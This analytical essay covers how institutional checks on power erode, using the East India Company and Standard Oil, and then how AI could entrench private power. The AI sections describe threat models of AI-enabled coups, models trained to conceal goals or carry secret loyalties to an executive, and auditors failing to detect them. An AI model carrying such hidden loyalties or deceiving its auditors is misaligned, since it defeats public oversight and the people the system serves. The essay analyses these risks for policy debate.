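Pierson's evidence for persistence is suggestive rather than strong. He cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's survey of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that line for fifty years or more, and ten were still above it around the end of the twentieth century. Fifty years is a long time for an organisation to stay that large, but most of the 40 did not. Pierson rejects the idea of permanent lock-in. He expects change to continue within limits until something wears away or overwhelms whatever sustained the path.

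### How checks fail while the rules stay the same

People who dislike a check can let it weaken without repealing it. In institutional drift, a rule stays the same but its effects change because circumstances do. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give the example of a regulator whose number of inspectors fails to keep up with the activity they inspect. If 50 inspectors cover 500 factories, each has ten to inspect. If the number of factories grows to 5,000 and no inspectors are added, each has a hundred, although no legislator has voted to weaken inspection. A company's promise about AI safety could drift in the same way if its models developed beyond what the promise was written to cover.

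*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) shows that people often help drift along, though it can also be an oversight. In 1974 the US Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Most health plans then belonged to insurers, who pooled the risks of many firms, but employers rushed to set up their own. When states later tried to extend health coverage, the clause stood in their way, and employers only had to stop Congress from amending it. Blocking a change is usually easier than passing one, and it attracts less attention.

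*Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes drift along with two more active processes, layering and conversion. In layering, reformers leave an old rule in place and add a new one that alters its effect. American conservatives who could not abolish Social Security, the public pension, created tax breaks for private retirement accounts that compete with it. In conversion, people turn an existing rule to a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 mainly to restrain business monopolies, but in 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott.

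Hacker expects opponents to choose among these methods according to the obstacles they face. If new laws are hard to pass but the old rule gives wide discretion to those who apply it, they will try conversion. If they can pass new laws but the old programme has strong defenders, they will add a layer. If both routes are difficult, they are left with drift. A precise, well-defended rule is therefore still vulnerable if nobody can update it.

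The damage is not always permanent, because the people who lose from drift may organise. Galvin and Hacker studied four areas of American policy in which drift had lasted a long time. It eventually led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance, where the people affected had to make do with partial remedies elsewhere.

### Elites who buy their power back

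A reform may also take away people's formal power and change very little, because they replace it with actual power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a mathematical model of this in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the paper among the work on how institutions last and change for which it awarded the two economists and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize.

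The model has a small elite, such as landowners, and a much larger number of citizens who work for the elite. In each period the two sides compete, and the winner decides whether wages will be competitive or held down by force, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. Democracy gives the citizens a fixed amount of extra power. Either side can add to its power by spending on lobbying, bribery, control of parties or armed men. The citizens' strength also rises and falls by chance, because it is hard to predict when large numbers of people will manage to organise.

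In practice, only the elite spends money on the fight over wages. Each landowner gains far more from low wages than each worker gains from high ones, and each worker would rather let other workers pay. The landowners keep spending until another pound would bring them no more than a pound in expected benefit.

Suppose that there are five landowners, that a pound buys one unit of power, and that a new democratic constitution gives the workers ten extra units. Winning is worth as much to the landowners as it was before, so they each spend an extra £2 to restore their old odds. In general, each member of the elite spends an extra *η*/(*φM*), where *η* is the citizens' advantage from democracy, *φ* is the power that each pound buys and *M* is the number of people in the elite. The landowners are then as likely to dictate wages as they were before, even though the workers have the vote.

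The model also implies that a small democratic reform may be worse than none. Up to a point, giving citizens a larger formal advantage makes elite control more likely, because the elite has more to lose from future democracy and spends more to prevent it. If the advantage is large enough, the spending is no longer worthwhile and democracy can become permanent.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Citizens must greatly outnumber the elite, the elite's membership must never change, and the stakes must be high enough for the elite to find spending worthwhile. The offset is complete only if a pound buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, each extra pound costs the elite the same as the last, and democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' strength. If democracy makes bribery or intimidation less effective, the offset is only partial and citizens gain from the reform.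 This case seems more realistic, so the elite's spending will probably cancel only some of a reform's effect.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the model with historical examples but do not test it statistically. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but landowners kept the plantations and used violence, disenfranchisement and limits on movement to keep labour cheap. Effective reform took almost another century. In England, Parliament gained power over the crown after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, old economic privileges also fell, and the change lasted. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that political reform works better if it also reduces what the elite gains from control or its means of obtaining that control.

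### What a lower chance of reversal does

Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *q* that somebody will remove or effectively constrain the holder of some power. The power lasts into its first year, and with chance 1 − *q* it survives that year and the wait begins again. So its average duration in years, *T*, satisfies *T* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*q*. Power therefore lasts 10 years on average if the yearly chance is 10%, and 100 years if it is 1%.

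The difference matters because a longer tenure leaves more time for abuse. The last column of the table combines the chance of reversal with the invented 3% yearly chance of serious abuse used earlier.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Average duration | Chance that the power lasts over 20 years | Chance that abuse comes before reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 12% | 24% |
| 3% | 33 years | 54% | 51% |
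| 1% | 100 years | 82% | 76% |

The person in charge is equally trustworthy in every row. Cutting the chance of reversal from 10% to 1%, as some people fear AI might do, would roughly triple the chance of abuse without making anyone less trustworthy.

Assuming a fixed yearly chance that the power ends also leaves out entrenchment. If the chance starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, to 9%, 8.1% and so on, the power has about a 36% chance of never ending. Most of the opportunity for reform then comes in the first few years. The yearly chance could also rise over time, since rulers make enemies and companies fall behind, and nobody has measured which pattern is more common.

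### The East India Company, 1600 to 1858

Few private bodies have held as much power as the English East India Company. Elizabeth I granted its charter on 31 December 1600, with a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Acemoglu and Robinson mention the abolition of trading monopolies among the effects of 1688, but this company's privileges lasted longer. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival, whose backers had promised the government a loan of £2 million. The old company bought £315,000 of the rival's stock, and by 1709 the two had merged. Parliament had taken away a formal privilege and the company had used its money to get it back, much as the model would predict.

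In 1764 the East India Company helped to defeat the Mughal emperor's forces, and the next year he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Its directors, who answered to shareholders in London, then controlled the taxes of tens of millions of people and had an army to enforce their wishes. They were not removed from government until 1858.

Parliament got its first real chance to check the company in 1772, when the company ran short of money. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a Regulating Act, which required the directors, among other things, to show ministers their correspondence from India. Until then the government had known little except what the company chose to tell it. A much stronger bill, which would have handed the company's affairs to commissioners, passed the House of Commons in 1783, but George III turned the House of Lords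 against it and dismissed the ministry. In 1784 William Pitt's government left the directors in place and set a Board of Control over them, an example of layering used to strengthen a check. Parliament opened most trade with India to other merchants in 1813, ended the company's remaining commercial business in 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

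The company was vulnerable because only Parliament could provide the loans and charter it needed. From 1793 the charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and each renewal gave merchants shut out by the monopoly an occasion to campaign against it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model sets no limit on how much an elite can spend to keep its power, but the company kept running into debt.

The Crown took over the East India Company's army and administration, and Indians remained under British rule until 1947. They had little say in the company's removal and did not gain the power to remove the Crown. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their model does not cover cases in which a new elite replaces the old one and continues its worst practices, a pattern that reminds them of Michels.

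### Standard Oil, 1870 to 1911

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, and by about 1880 they controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. In 1882 the owners placed their shares with nine trustees, who could then run some forty companies as one. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave this trust in 1892, but the ruling changed very little. The trustees dissolved the trust on paper but kept managing the companies together, and in 1899 they moved control to a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable.

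The federal government already had the Sherman Act, but for years it hardly used it against large manufacturers, and in 1895 the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in a case about sugar refining. Theodore Roosevelt's administration enforced it much more vigorously. The journalist Ida Tarbell published a detailed history of Standard Oil's methods from 1902 to 1904, federal investigators documented its secret railway rates, and the government sued the company in 1906. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up in May 1911, and Standard Oil was split into 34 companies.

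The breakup of Standard Oil came about thirty years after the company gained its dominance, 21 years after the Sherman Act and 19 years after the Ohio ruling. It required a president who wanted to enforce the law, courts that the company did not control, and public evidence of what the company had done. It was easier because the subsidiaries were already separate corporations, so a court could split them up without creating new ones, and because new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had helped competitors cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about two-thirds.

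Even then, each shareholder received a proportionate stake in all the successor companies, and Rockefeller grew richer as their shares rose. The ruling quickly ended the companies' common management, but their common ownership took many years to fade.

Two cases are too few to estimate the chance that a company's power will be reversed in a given year. Company government in India lasted 93 years and dominance in oil about thirty, which, read naively, would suggest yearly chances of roughly 1% and 3%. But these cases are famous partly because somebody eventually ended the companies' power. A fair sample would also include companies that lost their power within a few years and companies that still have it.

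## How AI could make private power harder to reverse

The East India Company lost its power because it kept needing loans and charters from Parliament. A court broke up Standard Oil after a journalist and federal investigators had documented its methods. Some researchers argue that AI could remove both weaknesses, the dependence on outsiders and the inability to hide from them. AI workers could replace the employees, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. A company's early lead in research could grow until no rival could catch up. Governments could come to need the leading companies for money, advice and defence, and the public could learn about these changes mainly through the companies' own products.

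### People who can refuse

Dictators have always needed soldiers and tax collectors, and company bosses need engineers. Any of these people can refuse orders, resign or talk to a newspaper. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could make such people unnecessary. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development, far beyond the models available when they wrote in April 2025.

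The new workforce could be very large. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that the biggest AI company could run about 10^23 calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for one human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them at once. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

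One of the three risk factors the report describes is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, since courts, legislators and the press will want government systems to follow the law. But they imagine an army that hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

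Once AI systems do most of the work of building new models, a chief executive could also have them pass a secret loyalty from one generation to the next, and few human engineers would be left to notice. Governments and armies might eventually use these models. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They are unsure whether detection will improve as fast as deception does. Auditors could test a model very thoroughly, but they might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing and no access to its training data.

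The last risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably restrict dangerous abilities even among their own staff. A chief executive could claim an exemption by citing productivity, and a head of state could cite national security. Researchers today need access to strong models to do their jobs, but automating their work would remove that reason for sharing.

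These risk factors can strengthen one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best research systems could more easily hide an AI system's loyalty from outside auditors.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, one of the report's authors, agreed with Zershaaneh Qureshi that armies are often slow to adopt new technology. This did not reassure her, because an army that has moved slowly for years may have little practice in vetting AI when a crisis suddenly makes it hurry. She added that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by convincing everyone else that they had won.

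Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Their argument is more persuasive about what would follow a seizure of power than about how likely one is. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a regime needs the people who take part. A ruler with an AI workforce could ignore such protests, and could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the takeover.

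In a milder version of the argument, AI makes private power harder to reverse even without a coup or an intelligence explosion. A chief executive who wants to bias an AI assistant's answers today may have to persuade a dozen employees, any of whom could leak the plan. If obedient AI systems did the engineering, the executive might not have to persuade anyone. The company would look the same from outside, with the same board and published rules.

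### How a short lead could become a long one

A company with no internal checks may still have rivals. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks the leading developers are only months apart, but points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the same gap in time could become a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly accelerates AI research.

Suppose a company makes progress ten times faster once its AI can do all the work of its researchers, and the leader reaches this point three months ahead of its nearest rival. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The rival makes three months of progress, which brings it to where the leader was when the speed-up began.

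The rival then speeds up too. The table shows progress in months at the old pace. In it, the leader's research slows back to that pace after six months, perhaps because the leader has already made the easier improvements.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 63 | 60 | 3 |

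The rival is never more than three calendar months behind. If it follows the leader's path *L* months later, the gap in capability equals *L* times the leader's average pace over the last *L* months. The gap widens while research accelerates, stays constant while the pace is steady, and narrows when the leader slows down. In this example, the leader's advantage stays at its largest for three months, then shrinks back to its original size over the next three.

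A temporary advantage could still become permanent if the leader uses it to stop the rival from catching up. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their work. But followers can usually match an earlier result for less money. The same report cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, so a result that cost $900 million in computing would cost about $100 million two years later. Thieves might also copy the leader's model.

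The example depends heavily on the tenfold speed-up. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. A tenfold pace lasting a whole year would therefore be near the top of what they expect. At a threefold pace, a three-month lead would be worth nine months of progress, a serious commercial advantage but probably not enough to overpower a country.

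What drives the acceleration in AI progress matters as well as its speed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an intelligence explosion driven only by software to concentrate power in one company or country by default. If progress also required better chips and more factories to make them, many countries and industries would take part, and each could withhold something the others needed.

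None of this has happened yet, and forecasters disagree about when research could be fully automated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%. This is nearly double its author's earlier estimate, and the post calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

### Governments that need the companies

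Cotra also worries that a government could come to depend on the AI company it is supposed to restrain. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive, she writes, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already do, because AI finds so many flaws in important programs that they have to use AI to fix them in time. If one company's systems were far better than everyone else's, the police and the army might have to rely on that company for protection, including protection from the company itself. Hadshar adds that these agencies could not properly vet the systems they were buying, since only the seller's own AI would be powerful enough to examine them.

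Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for advice. The US government learned of the December 2026 cryptographic weaknesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would presumably have found it hard to judge them without the companies' help. 80,000 Hours describes a much more extreme fictional scenario in which, by 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and the government's AI advisers all run on technology from a company called Apex. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the official models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president drops the idea without Apex having used force or broken any obvious rule.

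Hadshar describes three dynamics: power grabs, growing economic dependence on whoever owns the AI, and people losing the ability to understand what is going on. She worries most about a combination of them, because wealth can buy influence over information, and confusion makes it easier to seize both wealth and political office.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest account of economic dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep governments and markets roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting products. States also need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, so a state that treats them too badly harms itself. This second pressure is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI did this work, the second pressure would disappear and the first would weaken,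 even if nobody plotted against anyone. Companies and states that kept humans in charge would tend to lose to those that did not.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare relying on AI for income to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In their view, powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government that lives on oil needs taxpayers less, so it has less reason to build schools. By the "intelligence curse" they mean the same loss of incentive when the money comes from AI.

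Drago and Laine propose using the sources of a state's revenue as a practical warning sign. In 2022, taxes on all companies, not just AI companies, made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If AI companies' taxes reached shares like these, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse was taking hold.

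These figures also show the limits of the analogy. Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, but Norway is a rich democracy and Congo is one of the world's poorest countries. One explanation is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which would be good news for today's democracies. Hadshar accepts that this is possible but notes that oil provides about 70% of revenue in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state's income as its own. Perhaps institutions can withstand 30% of revenue coming from such a source but not 90%, and she expects AI eventually to provide nearly all revenue. No democracy has been in that position, so neither explanation has been properly tested.

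Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, note that both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and that each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers' spending reflects how threatened they feel. A state that doesn't need its people's work may therefore still look after them well. Omanis lived far better than Equatorial Guineans but had no more power to remove their ruler.

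Qureshi objected that pensioners and unemployed people vote even though they pay little tax. Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to take the vote away, and she expects some redistribution of AI wealth. But she worries about elections in which candidates compete over the size of state handouts while a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment. Unlike workers, who can strike, people who live on handouts have nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution may relieve poverty, but it makes citizens depend on the state for money, where the state once depended on their taxes.

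Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could shift much of the control to AI systems that nobody really directs, which might leave founders and executives as powerless as everyone else. Their work therefore supports the claim that citizens would lose leverage better than it supports the claim that private owners would gain it permanently.

The change might also give people some warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do every task. Hadshar likewise thinks that manual workers could become more valuable for a time, and that people might use this period to strengthen their institutions.

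### News through the companies' own systems

Michels noticed that party officials stayed in office partly because they edited the party's newspapers. Standard Oil did not control Ida Tarbell's articles about it. An AI company might have a good deal of control over what people learn about it if most people asked its assistant for the news, especially because each user would get a private answer that critics could not easily compare with anyone else's.

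Hadshar describes several ways this could go wrong, only some of which involve bad intentions. Events might move too fast for people to follow. Governments and large companies might have much better tools for understanding events than everybody else, because they own more data and can pay for more computing. Or a company might quietly train its models to favour its own interests. She cites Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as an early, clumsy and overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda.

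Much of the evidence so far is reassuring. Qureshi cited a study co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still got their news from mainstream sources and were harder to mislead than many had feared. She also doubted that users would trust ChatGPT about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people believed much of what they read on the internet once they had learned which sites to trust. She added that the general public may matter less than journalists and judges, who might need AI to keep up with their work. She grants that AI could also make fact-checking cheaper and leave people better informed than they are today.

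The risk of companies slanting their AI assistants is the most speculative part of the case. The public would have to rely heavily on a few assistants, the companies would have to slant them, and rivals, researchers and leakers would all have to miss the slant or fail to convince anyone of it. But if this did happen, it would weaken every other remedy, because people can't strike, sue or vote against something they don't know about.

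### Why correction might fail

Even if power over AI becomes highly concentrated, people may still be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses this difference between concentrated and permanent power. For humans to lose power permanently, they would have to hand important decisions to AI systems or their owners, lose meaningful influence over those decisions, and then lose every realistic way of recovering it. Each step needs separate evidence. For example, people who delegate a decision may keep the right to overrule it or to switch to another supplier.

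The steps in the case so far have very different support.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Researchers train models that hide a goal | Observed in experiments |
| Companies use their strongest models months before release | Observed |
| Software developers need AI to fix flaws quickly enough | Observed |
| AI replaces most soldiers, officials and paid workers | Extrapolated |
| AI companies provide most government revenue | Extrapolated |
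| Most people, judges and journalists get their news through AI | Extrapolated |
| A lead of a few months becomes too large to close | Needs an intelligence explosion |
| One company becomes able to overpower a major state | Needs an intelligence explosion |

The extrapolated steps assume that technological progress continues without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit and colleagues' account, notes that those scenarios share this assumption. A long pause, whether from technical limits or a shortage of money, would give institutions time to adapt.

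Hadshar faced a blunter version of the same objection. Almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, including most of today's rich and powerful, so people should be expected to stop it. She gave two main answers. An intelligence explosion might be over before slow institutions could respond, or people might not understand what was happening, because it was confusing or because someone was deliberately confusing them. She also noted that companies and countries already race for AI dominance although most of them cannot win. But her first answer applies only if progress is very fast, and the second relies on the speculative argument about information.

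In a simple model, there are four independent ways to remove an entrenched company: its staff rebel, a rival overtakes it, the government breaks it up, or a scandal turns the public against it. If each has a 3% chance of working in any year, the chance that at least one works is 11.5% (1 − 0.97^4 = 0.115), and the company's power lasts about nine years on average. If AI closes off one route, the average rises only to 11 years. If it closes off three, the average rises to 33 years, and the power becomes permanent only if AI closes off all four.

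The numbers are invented, but their pattern suggests that one surviving check could matter a great deal. Real checks, however, depend on one another. A government that wants to break up a company needs evidence, which often comes from the company's staff, and a rival that can supply whatever the company supplied. Losing one check may therefore weaken the others, which is why Hadshar worries about several dynamics at once.

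The argument that AI would make private power last longer seems fairly strong, because it requires only that obedient machines take over some work from people who could have refused to do it. The argument that AI would make such power permanent is much weaker. It requires nearly every way of reversing that power to disappear before people use any of them, and most of the arguments that this would happen depend on an intelligence explosion or near-total automation.

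### How 272 experts rated the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

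For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

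Power centralization had an average severity of 3.47, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. With precautions, the estimate fell to 11%, but power centralization was still one of five risks above 10%. One participant thought the risk was unusually persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

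The 18% is not an estimate of the chance that private power becomes permanent. The study's definition of the risk covered governments as well as companies and included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A single loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if the world recovered within a few years. Saeri and colleagues caution that their participants were risk specialists rather than tested forecasters, that worried people may have been more likely to take part, and that experts disagreed more than usual about risks with no historical record, including this one.

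All the experts, whatever their specialism, also named the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization appeared on 23.5% of these lists, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If the experts had chosen at random from the 24 risks, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists.

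## The case for leaving decisions with careful developers

Some people who run AI companies share these experts' concern but think careful developers should make most of the decisions themselves for now. They believe somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does, and they argue that the public is therefore safer when the people at the frontier take the dangers seriously.

Hardly any defenders of this position ask for unlimited power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best known of them, called it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubted that social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring. He wants companies to take voluntary precautions and persuade others to follow. He also expects government action to be necessary,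 but wants it to be simple and no more burdensome than it has to be, because rules often backfire and may coerce people who doubt the risks and could be right. In a June 2026 interview summarised in Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), he rejected both an absence of regulation and nationalisation. His position mainly concerns who should act first and how strong a case governments need before they intervene.

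In *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also names AI companies as a danger, in the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He writes that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could "brainwash". He found this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of an AI company, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*, and he wants a lot of scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves.

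### Four arguments for the builders

The first argument is that only the builders understand the systems well enough to judge them. The US government's June 2026 ban on foreign users of Fable gives this some support. The order came three days after the model's release on 9 June (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled the model for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but officials seemed to have learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

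If that account is right, officials withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people over a technical misunderstanding. The account comes from a company that wanted the order lifted, although the government did lift it within three weeks. The builders' expertise is only a reason to hear them, and Amodei himself lists it among his reasons for watching AI companies closely.

The second argument is speed. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei (2026) says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. This is a good argument against waiting for a statute before every decision. But the Fable order took three days, so officials who already have legal powers can move about as fast as a company. Decisions made quickly can also be reviewed afterwards.

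Defenders of careful developers also argue that wide access spreads dangerous capabilities, and that founders or trustees must be able to resist investors who want to sell a model too soon. In the June interview, Amodei said that holding back the Mythos model had cost Anthropic money. He also pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove most of the company's directors. If ordinary shareholders had full control of the board, they might have insisted on selling Mythos.

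### Who got Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that researchers had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Criminals with the same model could have searched for such flaws to exploit.

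Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The April partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic describes the second round in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and the current arrangements in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| 2026 | Who got access | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
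| April | 11 named outside partners and more than 40 other organisations | They build or maintain critical software |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| October | Security professionals who apply, in three tiers | The access that best suits their work |
| November | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, for Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's two verification programmes |

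Anthropic estimated that, for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It consulted the US government, the security industry and its existing partners before expanding, but it made the choice itself. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes the new members as invited.

These criteria are sensible, and the early results were good. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also made it possible for outsiders to check some of its claims later by publishing cryptographic hashes for many unfixed flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the company had those details in April.

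But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and by June about 200 organisations had Mythos. Even if only 200,000 needed access, that would be about one in a thousand. Some of the first partners, such as Google and Amazon, are also major investors in Anthropic. They run so much of the world's software that anyone choosing sensibly would probably have included them, but a company that gives access to its own investors cannot prove on its own that it chose impartially. Organisations that Anthropic left out had no independent body to appeal to.

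A careful developer should have restricted the model, published its criteria, reported the results and then handed the vetting of applicants to someone else. Anthropic did most of this. In April it suggested that an independent third-party body "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term, but in November it was still vetting applicants itself. OpenAI has done something similar. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and that only trusted testers would get the strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

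### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

People who find a security flaw in software usually tell its maintainers privately, give them time to fix it and then publish. Anthropic followed this custom with the OpenBSD flaw. The custom is less suited to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found in widely used cryptography, because they lie in the underlying mathematics and no single maintainer can repair them. Everyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to others, which normally takes years.

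The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and withheld their methods. They also supported the government's call for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

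The public part went badly at first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it and two other government offices said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged. The two companies did not explain that they had found the weaknesses until Saturday, in a statement they coordinated with the administration.

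Withholding the methods was surely right, since publishing them would have helped attackers long before most users could switch. Careful custodians might also have asked independent cryptographers, bound to secrecy, to confirm the findings and report publicly on how urgent they were. That same week, outside cryptographers similarly assessed a different attack, which Anthropic had published, and judged it impractical. Careful custodians could also have said what would have to happen before they published the methods, because otherwise the secrecy has no end date. The companies also reported to only one government, although people everywhere use the same cryptography.

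Suppose a careless company had made the discovery instead. It might have planned to publish everything at once, or it might have kept quiet and used the weaknesses to read a rival's messages or bet against Bitcoin before the news came out. Officials could have tried to stop the publication, and prosecutors could have punished some of the secret uses, but only if they had found out about them.

Two developers found the weaknesses separately within months of each other. That was probably the best protection against a company that would hide such a discovery, because it could not count on being the only one to make it. For the same reason, a careful company's silence protects the public only for a while. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

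### Who appoints the custodians?

Nobody outside these companies chose their leaders to guard the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Amodei has partly conceded the point. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an interviewer there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies and that power had become concentrated "almost by accident", which would mean the leaders were not selected for being careful.

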